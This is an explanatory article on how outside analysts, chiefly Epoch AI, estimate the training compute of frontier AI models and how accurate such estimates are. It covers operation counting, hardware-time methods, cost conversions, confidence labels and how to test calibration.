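# How accurate are outside estimates of the compute used to train frontier AI models?

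## What is training compute, and who estimates it from outside?

Training compute is the amount of calculation used to train an AI model. It is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single addition or multiplication. The totals are so large that researchers write them in powers of ten. For example, 2e25 FLOP means 2 followed by 25 zeros. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks training compute, calls it the best predictor of a model's broad abilities, and some AI laws impose requirements on models trained with more than a set amount.

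In 2022, the size, training data and training compute of many leading language models were still public. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) lists them for models from OpenAI, Google and DeepMind in an appendix table, with compute given in FLOP. Developers now publish much less. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have not published the size, amount of training data or training time of several of their most resource-intensive models. For these models, the public has only estimates by outsiders, who work from available evidence without access to the developer's records. Epoch AI's much-quoted figure of 2e25 FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-4 is one such estimate.

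### Parameters, tokens and the stages of training

A language model is a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. It takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) divides training into two stages. In pretraining, the model predicts the next token across an enormous body of text, and the training software keeps adjusting the parameters to improve the predictions. In post-training, the developer tunes the model to follow instructions and improve at particular skills such as coding.

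Pretraining compute depends on both model size and the amount of training text, because the computer runs calculations with the parameters for every token. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* includes two DeepMind models that show this in its table. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and trained on 325 billion tokens. Chinchilla had a quarter of the parameters, 70 billion, and trained on about four times the text, 1.34 trillion tokens. Their training compute was almost equal, at 5.46e23 and 5.63e23 FLOP, though someone who knew only the parameter counts would have guessed that Gopher took far more.

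Compute is harder to estimate for the many recent models that use a mixture-of-experts design. Each token passes through only some of the model's parameters, and the compute depends on these active parameters rather than on the total. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) lists 116.8 billion parameters for the larger model, of which 5.1 billion are active for any one token. The Chinese company DeepSeek (2024) reports 671 billion total parameters and 37 billion active ones for its V3 model, a standard test case for outside estimates.

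Post-training used to take a negligible share of training compute. It took about 5,000 of the 2.788 million chip-hours that DeepSeek reported for V3, or less than 0.2%. Reinforcement learning has changed this. In this kind of post-training, the model attempts problems and the software strengthens whatever behaviour led to good results, which requires generating a great deal of text. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments, lists about 258,000 chip-hours for the reinforcement-learning stage of one Chinese model, MiniMax-M1, about fifty times what DeepSeek used for all of V3's post-training. For OpenAI's first reasoning models, the o-series, Epoch AI could only guess that the added training took between 1% and 30% of the compute used to train the underlying model. An estimate that covers only pretraining may therefore be nearly complete for some models but well short of the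 total for others.

### The final run and everything before it

By convention, a model's training compute covers only the final training run, which produced the released version, and leaves out earlier experiments. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) adopted this rule in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* because developers often train a system several times to find good settings, but their papers often do not report the extra runs.

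The excluded compute is usually the larger share. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared the cost of final runs with total spending on research and development compute at three companies. Final runs accounted for 9.6% of the spending at OpenAI, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. Z.ai and MiniMax are Chinese developers that disclosed their spending when they went public. The rest of the spending went to experiments, synthetic data and models that were never released.

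These shares are rough because they measure money rather than FLOP, and experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than a big final run does. The cost of the final runs is also mostly an outside estimate. For MiniMax's video model Hailuo 02, Denain and Wu could only place the cost between $5 million and $51 million, and without the Hailuo family MiniMax's share falls to about 12%. Still, the general picture holds at all three companies, and it shows why people shouldn't confuse a company's compute budget with the much smaller amount spent on a training run. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* reports that OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute in 2026, but nobody can infer the size of any single model's training run from that number.

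### Measuring error as a ratio

The factor error of an estimate is the larger of the estimate and the disclosed value, divided by the smaller. If an analyst estimates that a model took 5e25 FLOP to train and the developer then publishes a figure of 3.8e25, the factor error is 5 ÷ 3.8, or about 1.3. An estimate of 2.9e25, which is too low, would have about the same factor error. A factor error of 1 means the estimate is exact, and a factor error of 3 means it is either three times the disclosed value or a third of it.

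Measuring the error in an estimate by subtraction would be misleading. The analyst in the example missed by 1.2e25 FLOP, which is nearly forty times the entire training compute of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, but the estimate is still good for a model of that size. The systems that Sevilla and colleagues collected range from around 1e4 FLOP in the 1950s to around 1e24 by 2022, and only ratios make errors comparable across twenty powers of ten. Percentages treat overestimates and underestimates unequally, since an estimate ten times too high is off by 900%, while one ten times too low is off by only 90%.

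Another reason is that outsiders typically multiply several uncertain numbers together, so the errors multiply too. If an outsider guesses 1.5 times the true number of chips and twice the true training time, the estimate is three times too high, whatever the size of the model. Sevilla and colleagues allowed for such errors in their statistics by multiplying each estimate by a random number between ½ and 2. They chose that range because two estimation methods had differed by about that much when applied to the same few papers.

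One way to judge an error of a factor of 3 is to compare it with the growth in training compute. Epoch AI found that the training compute of leading models rose four to five times a year up to May 2024. At that pace, a factor of 1.3 corresponds to about two months of progress, a factor of 3 to eight or nine months, and a factor of 10 to around a year and a half. Errors can also be compared with the step between model generations. OpenAI historically raised training compute about a hundredfold with each whole-numbered GPT, with GPT-5 as the exception, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5*. An error of a factor of 3 is acceptable for charting a decade of growth, but even a factor of 1.3 may be too large for determining whether a model falls above or below a legal threshold.

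### The estimators

Most published estimates originate with Epoch AI, an independent nonprofit founded in 2021. Its database grew out of the work of Sevilla and colleagues, who recorded the training compute of 123 milestone systems. They took their estimation techniques from *AI and Compute*, a 2018 OpenAI analysis by Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez that covered 15 systems. The database now holds over 3,600 models, the oldest from 1950. Epoch AI looks for new releases both manually and with an automated weekly search, and aims to add major models within two weeks.

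Epoch AI copies compute figures into the database when developers have published them, and makes its own estimates only when they haven't. Notes on individual entries record the reasoning, and a label on each entry indicates how far off the value might be. This makes Epoch AI the easiest of the estimators to check, which is why much of the evidence on accuracy concerns its figures.

SemiAnalysis, by contrast, is a commercial research firm specialising in semiconductors and AI, which Dylan Patel started alone in 2020. According to AI Engineer's *Semiconductor and AI infrastructure research*, its customers are AI companies, chipmakers, cloud providers and investors, and it uses models of the industry to track chip production and forecast the power capacity of data centres. It therefore approaches training compute from the supply side, with a good idea of who has which chips. Brown's profile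 in the technology publication The Information, *How Dylan Patel and SemiAnalysis Grabbed Sway in Silicon Valley*, describes Patel as a hybrid of media, tech and investing. Sources inside the industry can give such a firm facts that a nonprofit lacks, but those facts are harder for outsiders to check.

The remaining estimators are individuals on forums such as LessWrong. They have no special access, and they often show their arithmetic in full. For example, one might start with a report that a building holds 32,000 chips, assume three months of training at a plausible speed, and get a result near 1e26 FLOP. Readers can dispute each step, but they usually cannot confirm that the developer used that building for that model.

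People who use compute estimates seldom make their own. Stanford HAI bases its training compute charts on Epoch AI's data and refers readers to Epoch AI for the methods. It also warns that its comparison of American and Chinese models in recent years cannot be fully substantiated, because the American developers have not reported their compute. Epoch AI says that the UK government and major policy institutions cite its research, and that policymakers and journalists use its data. A mistake in one database entry can therefore appear in a government paper, a news story and a Stanford chart, which will seem to be three independent sources that agree.

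### What developers do publish

Testing an outside estimate needs a disclosure, meaning a figure from the developer. Disclosures come in several forms, and most still require some work from the outsider.

| Form | Example | What the outsider must still supply |
|---|---|---|
| FLOP total | Meta, Llama 3 405B: 3.8e25 FLOP | Nothing for pretraining; an allowance for later stages |
| Model size and tokens | Meta, Llama 3 405B: 405 billion parameters, 15.6 trillion tokens | A conversion into FLOP |
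| Chip-hours | OpenAI, gpt-oss-120b: 2.1 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips | The speed at which the chips actually ran |
| Cost | DeepSeek, V3: $5.576 million | The price of a chip-hour, then the speed |
| Comparison | Meta, Llama 3 405B: almost 50 times the largest Llama 2 | The compute of the older model |

Of these figures, a FLOP total is the best for testing outside estimates, but it is also the rarest for recent leading models. Model size and token count together are nearly as good if the developer gives the number of active parameters. Chip-hours (the number of chips multiplied by the hours they ran) measure how long the hardware ran but not how much computation it did, because no chip runs at its peak speed throughout a training run.

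Cost is weaker evidence of compute than chip-hours. DeepSeek's cost figure adds no information to its chip-hours, because DeepSeek multiplied its 2.788 million hours by an assumed rental price of $2 per hour. It also stated that the figure excludes earlier research and experiments, a qualification that much of the later commentary dropped. A cost published without chip-hours is even less informative. Dario Amodei, by then chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in an essay reproduced as *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls* that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost "a few $10M's to train", which could mean $20 million or $50 million, and declined to be more exact. The price of a chip-hour is also uncertain, and Denain and Wu allow for anything from $1.50 to $3.00.

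A comparison with another model gives an accurate estimate only if the figure for that other model is accurate. Meta gave the total for Llama 3 as well as the multiple, "almost 50 times" the largest Llama 2, so a reader can divide to get a little under 8e23 FLOP for the Llama 2 model. If Meta had published only the multiple, any error in the estimate for Llama 2 would have carried over to the estimate for Llama 3.

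Developers also mix precise and vague statements about the same model. OpenAI gave the chip-hours of gpt-oss-120b to two digits but described its training data only as "trillions of tokens", which could mean 2 trillion or 20 trillion. For the smaller gpt-oss-20b, it said only that the model needed "almost 10x fewer" hours. The table in *Buy versus Build an LLM* has many such gaps. For Baidu's ERNIE 4.5, it lists the number of chips, 2,016, but neither the hours nor the tokens, so the total compute can't be calculated from it. For Apertus-70B, it lists the size, tokens, chips and hours, which is enough to calculate the compute in two separate ways and check whether the results agree.

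## How do outsiders reach a figure the developer has not given?

Outsiders have two main ways to calculate training compute. Operation counting starts from the size of the model and the amount of training text. The hardware-time method starts from the number of chips, their speed and their running time. If the developer has revealed only a cost, an outsider can convert it into chip time and then use the hardware-time method. When a developer has revealed even less, Epoch AI sometimes infers compute from the model's test scores, a method called benchmark imputation.

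### Counting the operations

To process a token, the computer represents it as a list of numbers, multiplies those numbers by the model's parameters and adds up the products. Each active parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, so it accounts for 2 FLOP per token. Researchers call this calculation, from input to prediction, the forward pass.

In training, a backward pass follows. The software compares the prediction with the real next token and works back through the model's layers to find out how each parameter should change. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* explains why this costs about twice as much as the forward pass. For each layer, the computer has to calculate how the error depends on the layer's parameters, in order to adjust them, and how it depends on the layer's inputs, in order to carry on to the layer before. Each of these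 calculations takes about as much work as the forward pass did. The backward pass therefore adds 4 FLOP to the original 2, which gives the standard rule:

Training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × tokens

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) used this rule to compare models of very different sizes. For DeepMind's Gopher, the rule gives 6 × 280 billion parameters × 325 billion tokens, or 5.46e23 FLOP. This matches Gopher's published total to three digits, and the rule matches Chinchilla's total just as closely. These matches suggest that whoever compiled the totals also used the rule, so they don't confirm that it is accurate. Even a published figure may be a calculation rather than a measurement.

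For a mixture-of-experts model, the rule uses the number of active parameters. Using the total instead would make the result for DeepSeek-V3 18 times too high. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, made a similar correction for Google's T5, in which only half the parameters are active for any one token.

Some parameters are used in almost no arithmetic. The input embedding is a table of numbers for each token, and looking them up requires no multiplication. This matters little for a large model but can matter for a small one. Epoch AI added up the operations layer by layer for the original Transformer, the 2017 Google model on which today's language models are based, and got 7.0e18 FLOP. Applying the simple rule to all 213 million parameters gives 9.6e18 FLOP, almost 1.4 times as much, mainly because 62 million of them are in embedding tables.

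The token count in the rule is the number of tokens processed, including repeats. Training on 2 trillion tokens three times takes as much compute as training on 6 trillion tokens once. If a developer gives the size of its dataset but not the number of passes over it (called epochs), an outsider who assumes a single pass will underestimate the compute by a factor equal to the number of passes.

### When attention matters

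The rule also omits part of attention, the mechanism that relates each token to the tokens before it. Comparing tokens takes calculations that involve no parameters, and the number of comparisons per token grows with the length of the text. *CWM* (2025), a paper on a model for writing code, derives the number of extra calculations per training token as 6 × layers × context length × width. Context length is the number of tokens the model handles at once, and width is how many numbers represent each token. In a standard design, the ratio of these extra calculations to the ones the rule counts is the context length divided by 12 times the width. Kaplan and colleagues could ignore the extra calculations because their context length was only 1,024 tokens.

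The largest Llama 3.1 model has a width of 16,384, according to *Parallelization Strategies for Dense LLM Deployment* (2026). At that width, attention adds 4% to the model's compute when the context is about 8,000 tokens long and 67% when it is 128,000. Meta used the longer contexts only late in training, raising the length in six stages over about 800 billion tokens. Even if Meta had processed all those tokens at the full length, attention would have added only about 7% to total training compute. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives attention's share as about 2% for its model, and OpenAI's GPT-3 paper gives it as usually less than 10%.

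The simple rule leaves out attention, which would be a serious omission for a narrow model trained mostly on long texts. With a width of 4,096 and a context of 128,000 tokens, ordinary attention would use about 2.7 times as much compute as everything else, so the rule would capture only about a quarter of the total.

### Multiplying chips by time

The hardware-time method uses a different product:

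Training compute ≈ number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × training time

Epoch AI illustrates it with ImageGPT, an image model that OpenAI released in 2020. OpenAI said that training the largest version took "roughly 2500 V100-days", meaning the work of 2,500 Nvidia V100 chips for one day, or of fewer chips for longer. A V100 can reach 125e12 FLOP per second, a day has 86,400 seconds, and Epoch AI assumed a utilisation of 30%:

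2,500 × 86,400 × 125e12 × 0.3 = 8.1e21 FLOP

Only the first number came from OpenAI. The peak speed depends on the number format, which OpenAI did not state. Epoch AI assumed a 16-bit format because a large company was likely to have engineers who could make it work. It chose 30% utilisation, the low end of its usual range, because the V100 reaches its top speed only when the model's layers have suitable dimensions. At 40%, the result would have been 1.1e22.

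**Utilisation.** Chips fall short of their peak speed because they spend time waiting for data from memory or other chips. Epoch AI gives 30% to 50% of peak speed as typical for large training runs, and many published values fall in that range. Llama 3.1 reached 38% to 41%, according to *Thus Spake Long-Context Large Language Model* (2025). *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023) calculates 49% for Meta's earlier LLaMA 65B. GPT-3 was lower, at about 25%, and Google's LaMDA was higher, at 56.5%.

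Utilisation on newer hardware may fall outside this range. The *Beam Model Technical Report* gives 21% for steady pretraining on Nvidia's B300 chips, or 18% counting the slow periods after restarts. An outsider who assumed 40% would have overestimated that model's compute by about a factor of two. Epoch AI describes the quality of its utilisation data as poor.

**Number format.** Chips calculate faster when each number has fewer bits. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) lists peak speeds of about 504, 1,008 and 2,015 trillion FLOP per second for one of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, doubling with each step down in format. Epoch AI counts an operation the same whatever its number format, so an outsider who guesses the wrong format gets the wrong chip speed and an estimate that is wrong by the same factor. Its example is MedBERT, a medical language model trained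 for a week on one V100. The developers did not report the number format or whether they used the chip's fastest circuits, and Epoch AI says these unknowns could change the estimate by a factor of 4.

If the developer does not state the number format, Epoch AI recommends assuming 32-bit numbers for models from before 2019 and 16-bit ones for large corporate models after that. The format is harder to guess for academic models. Epoch AI asked a few PhD students how they had optimised their training runs, and they typically said they just started training and waited.

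The number format also affects which utilisation is reasonable to assume. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) reports that a test of DeepSeek-V3's design ran at 368 trillion FLOP per second on each Nvidia H100 chip, using 8-bit numbers. That is 37% of the H100's 16-bit peak but 19% of its 8-bit peak. An outsider who assumed the usual 40% utilisation would therefore overestimate the compute by a factor of more than two if they correctly guessed the format, but would be nearly right if they wrongly assumed 16-bit numbers.

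Some runs use more than one number format. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (2026) describes a run on 6,144 chips that mixed 4-bit, 8-bit and 16-bit calculations and switched entirely to 16-bit during debugging. Its engineers calculated an effective peak speed by weighting each format by its share of the operations, which an outsider would rarely know. Slower operations take up more of the time, so the effective speed is lower than a simple average. If half the operations run at 500 trillion per second and half at 2,000 trillion, the effective speed is 800 trillion, while the simple average is 1,250 trillion.

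### Working back from a cost

If the developer has revealed what the training cost, outsiders can divide that by a price per chip-hour to get the number of chip-hours, then use the hardware-time method to estimate the compute. For example, the French company Mistral released Mistral Large in February 2024, and its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, told the *Wall Street Journal* that the model had cost around $20 million to train, according to Axios' *How Mistral became French for AI* (2024). Epoch AI combined this figure with rental prices from the French cloud company Scaleway to estimate that the training used 1.1e25 FLOP.

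The arithmetic is easy to retrace if the chips were H100s. An H100 running at its 16-bit peak performs 3.56e18 FLOP an hour (*FLOP, FLOPs, FLOPS, IsoFLOP*, 2026). At $2.60 an hour, $20 million pays for 7.7 million chip-hours, which produce 1.1e25 FLOP at 40% utilisation. The price is plausible, since Scaleway's *Build, train, and deploy your AI with the sovereign European cloud* listed a slower version of the H100 at €2.73 an hour in October 2025. But under other reasonable assumptions, with Denain and Wu's price range of $1.50 to $3.00 an hour and a utilisation of 30% to 50%, $20 million could have paid for anything from 7e24 to 2.4e25 FLOP.

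List prices are a poor guide to what a large developer pays. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, found that costs based on cloud rental prices were about twice as high on average as those based on owning the hardware. They also asked cloud companies for quotes and learned that actual prices could be well below list prices. If Mistral had a discount, its $20 million bought more compute than Epoch AI estimated.

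Estimates based on cost can also be too high. For Meta's OPT-175B, the training log recorded 793.5 hours at $2,500 an hour, or $1.98 million. Cottier and colleagues had estimated $1.5 million from rental prices and $700,000 from the cost of owning the hardware. Someone who started from the true cost and used their hourly prices would have overestimated the chip-hours by a factor of 1.3 with the rental price or 2.8 with the ownership cost.

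It is also unclear what Mensch's $20 million covered. Cottier and colleagues estimate that developing a model takes 1.2 to 4 times as much compute as its final training run, with a middle value of 2.2. If the $20 million included experiments, dividing by 2.2 would reduce the estimate for the final run to about 5e24. Vaguer remarks lead to even wider ranges. Epoch AI derived a ninefold range, from 1.1e25 to 1.0e26, from Anthropic's comment that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost "a few tens of millions of dollars".

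### Where the inputs come from

A technical paper is the best source for any of these inputs, but for closed models outsiders often depend on remarks by executives. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk confirms that Grok 3 is coming soon* reports Musk's statement that Grok 3's pretraining used ten times as much compute as Grok 2. The outlet inferred the figure of about 100,000 H100s from the timing and from earlier reports about the data centre of xAI, Musk's AI company. An estimate that uses both numbers may appear to rest on two statements by the company, but only the first number came from Musk.

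Outsiders can also estimate chip counts from power capacity. OpenAI disclosed the total power capacity of its data centres, which Epoch AI converted into the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s. Like a company's compute budget, this total gives only an upper limit for a single training run.

Developers of closed models seldom announce how long training took. Outsiders can narrow it down from the dates when a data centre opened and the model came out, or rely on leaks, as with GPT-4. For models with no known training time, Cottier and colleagues used 33 days, the median of the known values in their dataset. They treated chip-hours as accurate to within a factor of 3.

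Outsiders sometimes record a different figure from the one they calculate. Inflection AI said that Inflection-2.5 took 40% of the compute of GPT-4. Epoch AI used its own GPT-4 estimate to calculate 8.4e24 FLOP for Inflection-2.5, but it recorded 1.0e25, the amount Inflection had reported for the previous version. It assumed that the better model had used at least as much compute. This assumption is sensible, but it could be wrong if Inflection used a more efficient training method.

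### How the ranges multiply

Suppose a developer trained a model on H100s in a 16-bit format and published nothing about the run. An outsider might end up with the following ranges:

| Input | Likely evidence | Low | High | High ÷ low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | Press report about a data centre | 15,000 | 30,000 | 2 |
| Training time | Opening and release dates | 60 days | 120 days | 2 |
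| Utilisation | Comparison with other models | 30% | 50% | 1.7 |
| Training compute | The product, at 989e12 FLOP per second per chip | 2.3e25 | 1.5e26 | 6.7 |

The highest result is almost seven times the lowest, even though none of these ranges is especially wide. If the developer might have used 8-bit numbers instead, at the same utilisation, the highest result doubles to 3.1e26, which is 13 times the lowest.

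However, the three inputs are unlikely to all be at the same extreme. If the errors are independent and each range has a 90% chance of containing the true value, the 90% range for the product is about 3.4e25 to 1.0e26, a factor of 3 from end to end. Independence is an optimistic assumption when a single leak supplies both the number of chips and the training time. Cottier and colleagues combined the uncertainties in their cost estimates similarly, by drawing random values for every input thousands of times. Their estimates of the cost of training on owned Nvidia-type chips were generally accurate to within a factor of three or four.

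### Why Epoch AI prefers to count operations

Epoch AI counts operations whenever it has enough information, because the hardware-time method usually requires a guess about utilisation. Meta wrote that 2,048 Nvidia A100 chips would take about 21 days to train LLaMA 65B on 1.4 trillion tokens (Meta's paper, quoted in *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training*). Operation counting gives 5.5e23 FLOP with no guesswork. The hardware-time method gives 3.5e23 at 30% utilisation and 5.8e23 at 50%. An outsider who knew the exact number of chips and had a good figure for the time could still have underestimated the compute by a factor of 1.6.

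When both methods are possible, Epoch AI advises using one to check the other. On the few models it tried, they agreed to within a factor of 1.7. They disagree more on OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. Its 2.1 million H100-hours imply 2.2e24 to 3.7e24 FLOP at the usual utilisation. But its 5.1 billion active parameters and "trillions of tokens" imply only 6e23 FLOP, even if "trillions" means 20 trillion. The first estimate is four to six times the second. One possible explanation is that the chips ran far below 30% of their peak, which would make the hardware-time figure too high. Another is that the chip-hours include a lot of reinforcement learning, which a count of pretraining tokens would miss.

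Operation counting also depends on accurate inputs. If an outsider has to guess the number of both active parameters and training tokens, and each could plausibly vary by a factor of 4, their product could vary by a factor of 16, which is worse than in the hardware example above. Outsiders usually have to guess both for the best-known closed models. In 2025, Epoch AI listed 33 models that it believed had taken at least 1e25 FLOP to train. It based only seven of those estimates on parameter count and dataset size, and none of the seven models came from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

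## What accuracy do the estimators claim, and what would be a fair test?

Epoch AI labels its confidence in the entries in its database as Confident, Likely or Speculative. *Estimation*, part of the database's documentation, defines each label as a 90% interval, meaning that the true value should lie inside the range about nine times out of ten. For Confident entries, the range runs from a third of the recorded value to three times that value. The factor is 10 for Likely entries and 31 for Speculative ones.

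| Label | 90% interval | Range for an entry of 1e25 FLOP | Median factor error | Share within a factor of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | ±3× | 3.3e24 to 3e25 | 1.6 | 70% |
| Likely | ±10× | 1e24 to 1e26 | 2.6 | 38% |
| Speculative | ±31× | 3.2e23 to 3.1e26 | 4.1 | 26% |

The last two columns show what to expect if the labels are right and the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. The bell curve is an assumption added to Epoch AI's definition. The top of the Speculative range is nearly a thousand times the bottom, about as much as the training compute of leading models grows in four or five years.

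### How Epoch AI assigns the labels

An entry is Confident if the developer reported all the details, or if the only missing input varies little, such as utilisation. More ambiguity can move an entry to Likely, as with MedBERT, whose number format is unknown. Estimates that rest almost entirely on plausible ranges for unreported inputs are typically Speculative, and Epoch AI gives GPT-4 as an example.

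Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*, a chart page that republishes Epoch AI's data, includes a newer description that puts more weight on the reliability of the source. If a technical paper disclosed 30,000 H100 chips running for 45 days, the estimate would be Confident. It would be Likely if the number of chips came from a detailed leak, an engineer's remarks on a podcast or the size of a data centre. Speculative estimates are best guesses, based for instance on the compute of models with similar abilities.

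The range for Confident entries is wider than necessary in a case like the run on 30,000 chips. If that run used 16-bit numbers and utilisation was between 30% and 50%, it took between 3.5e25 and 5.8e25 FLOP, so an estimate in the middle would be off by a factor of 1.3 at most. If most Confident entries are this well documented, far more than 90% of them should fall within a factor of 3.

GPT-4's category is less clear. Epoch AI called its GPT-4 estimate "Speculative" because the estimate relied on secondhand reporting about the hardware and training time, but under the newer description a detailed leak could count as "Likely". In its 2025 list of models above 1e25 FLOP, Epoch AI used a different set of tags and marked GPT-4 "Low-precision", a step above "Speculative". Anyone checking a label therefore needs to know which label the entry had at the time and how Epoch AI defined it then.

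Each label also covers training compute, parameters and dataset size together, and describes whichever of the recorded values is the most uncertain. Epoch AI's *Records*, a guide to the database's fields, notes that this is typically compute. But an entry could be Speculative because nobody knows the size of the dataset, even if published chip-hours give a good estimate of the compute. The labels should therefore be slightly too cautious for compute alone, with somewhat more than nine in ten values inside the range.

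In the database's FAQ, Epoch AI writes that Confident records "are accurate within a factor of 3x", which sounds like a guarantee because it leaves out the 90%. Under the full definition, one Confident record in ten could be off by more than a factor of three without the label being wrong.

### What estimators claimed before

Epoch AI originally defined the labels in words, without numerical ranges. In its early 2024 *Epoch Database Guide*, for example, an entry was Speculative if Epoch AI had made "multiple assumptions which could be wrong". According to its *Changelog*, Epoch AI switched to 90% intervals on 19 June 2024.

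Estimators had made numerical claims about accuracy before then, but for their estimates as a group. In OpenAI's 2018 analysis *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, better known as *AI and Compute*, Amodei and Hernandez aimed to be correct "within a factor 2-3". They were more cautious about the hardware-time method, saying it could easily be off by a factor of 2 or occasionally more. When OpenAI later added systems from before 2012, it aimed only for the right order of magnitude, because many old papers left out details of the computers.

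The 2018 analysis offers some support for its claim. Amodei and Hernandez estimated the compute of five systems by both operation counting and the hardware-time method, and the two results differ by a factor of 1.4 at most. For AlexNet, an image-recognition model from 2012, they are 4.7e17 and 5.0e17 FLOP. The estimate for Google's translation system was much less certain. The production version used between 10 and 100 times as much training as the version in the paper, so they multiplied by 32, the midpoint on a logarithmic scale. That step alone could be wrong by a factor of 3. They also had help that outsiders usually lack, since they confirmed most of their figures with the papers' authors and some of the systems were OpenAI's own.

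In 2022, Sevilla and colleagues expected most of their estimates to be accurate within a factor of about two. They based this on comparing estimation methods with each other, not with figures that developers published later. They had also received few corrections since publishing the dataset, but this is weak evidence because most readers could not know the true values.

TIME magazine published a chart of Epoch AI's data with another early claim, that the estimates were within a factor of 2 of the true value for most models and within a factor of 5 for those with undisclosed compute, such as GPT-4. Epoch AI later labeled its GPT-4 estimate Speculative, which implies much more uncertainty. Under the table's bell-curve assumption, a Speculative estimate has only about a 56% chance of being within a factor of 5.

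The accuracy claimed for the least certain estimates has therefore fallen over time. This doesn't mean that the estimators became less skilled, because Amodei and Hernandez chose systems with enough published information to estimate, whereas Epoch AI now also records figures for models whose developers publish almost nothing.

### What calibration requires

The labels are well calibrated if about nine in ten disclosed values fall inside the range given for the estimate. Each label needs a separate check, because very accurate Likely estimates could otherwise offset Confident ones that miss too often. A range can also be too wide. If every Speculative estimate were within a factor of 3 of the disclosed value, the label would lead readers to distrust good estimates.

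Small samples make it hard to tell whether a 90% range is labeled correctly. Suppose developers disclose the compute of ten models whose estimates had 90% ranges, and the label is right. There is a 35% chance that all ten values fall inside their ranges, and a 26% chance that eight or fewer do. If the ranges contained the true value only 70% of the time, there would still be a 15% chance that nine or ten values fell inside. Ten cases can show that a label is badly wrong, but they can't reliably distinguish 90% from 80%.

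These calculations also assume that the errors are independent, which they often aren't. Epoch AI used its GPT-4 estimate to work out the compute of Inflection-2.5, so a mistake about GPT-4 could produce two misses. Many estimates from other sources have no label or range. The best available measure for those is how often they fall within a fixed factor of the true value, such as two, three or ten.

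### Three rules for a fair test

A fair test requires an estimate published before the developer published its figure. An analyst who already knows the answer can easily, even unintentionally, choose a utilisation or training time that produces it. If there were several earlier estimates, the fairest choice is the last one before the disclosure, since picking the one closest to the developer's figure would overstate the estimator's accuracy.

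The two figures must also measure the same thing. *Records* defines training compute as pretraining plus fine-tuning, but a developer may publish a total for pretraining alone. Epoch AI also includes the compute used to train any existing model that the developer built on, which the developer may leave out. Some developers count a multiplication and the addition that follows it as one operation, while Epoch AI counts two, so their figures for the same run would differ by a factor of 2. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) treats such ambiguities as an obstacle to using compute in regulation.

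A change in the model itself can cause the same problem. Epoch AI's 2025 list gave 5.2e25 FLOP for Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth while the model was still in training, and called the figure preliminary. If Meta had then trained it for longer than planned, the resulting difference between the estimate and the final compute would not have been an error in the estimation method.

Finally, the estimate must not be a copy of the developer's figure. For models with reported compute, such as Inflection-2, Epoch AI's entry matches the developer's figure because it is taken from it. The database has a field for how Epoch AI obtained each value, and Our World in Data uses this field to separate reported figures from estimated ones. Our World in Data's "estimated" group also includes a few models for which Epoch AI hasn't recorded the method, so those need checking by hand.

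### Calculation, inference and agreement

Tests that follow these rules can still differ in difficulty. The easier kind is a calculation test, in which the developer has disclosed the model's size and amount of training data, and the outsider only has to convert them into FLOP. This leaves little room for error. In Epoch AI's entry for Llama 2 70B, for example, the model's 70 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens give 8.4e23 FLOP, while Meta's published chip-hours give 7.7e23 at 40% utilisation. Success in a calculation test mainly confirms that the standard formula works, and it doesn't confirm even that if the developer used the same formula to calculate its own total.

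An inference test is harder because the outsider has to work from indirect evidence, such as a leak, a data centre's size, a remark about cost or the model's test scores. Outsiders have estimated the compute for GPT-4, Mistral Large and GPT-4o this way. If the developers published compute figures, comparing those figures with the estimates would test the outsiders' judgement about the evidence as well as their arithmetic. Inference tests are therefore the best guide to how accurate estimates for closed models are.

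Agreement between outside estimates doesn't establish that they are accurate. Two analysts who rely on the same leaked chip count will get similar results even if the leak is wrong. Agreement is stronger evidence if their sources are independent, for instance if one starts from power capacity and the other from a leaked token count. Sevilla and colleagues based their claim of accuracy within a factor of two on agreement between two methods. Comparing methods can reveal a bad assumption about utilisation, but it can't show how far both results are from a figure that nobody has published.

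### Recovering overwritten estimates

The current database is a poor record of past errors. Under the procedure in the *Epoch Database Guide*, a reviewer who finds a wrong value replaces it in the same cell. The download described in Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* (2025) is a single file that Epoch AI updates daily. Suppose Epoch AI had estimated 2e25 FLOP for a model and the developer then disclosed 8e25. After Epoch AI entered the new figure, the file would show 8e25 and no sign of the fourfold error. Comparing today's database with developers' figures would therefore make the estimates look much more accurate than they were.

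The database keeps some traces of changes. A "Last modified" field gives the date a row last changed, but not what changed or the previous value. The notes on an entry may preserve the old reasoning, if nobody has rewritten them. The guide also describes an automatic monthly backup, which Epoch AI saves to its own Google Drive.

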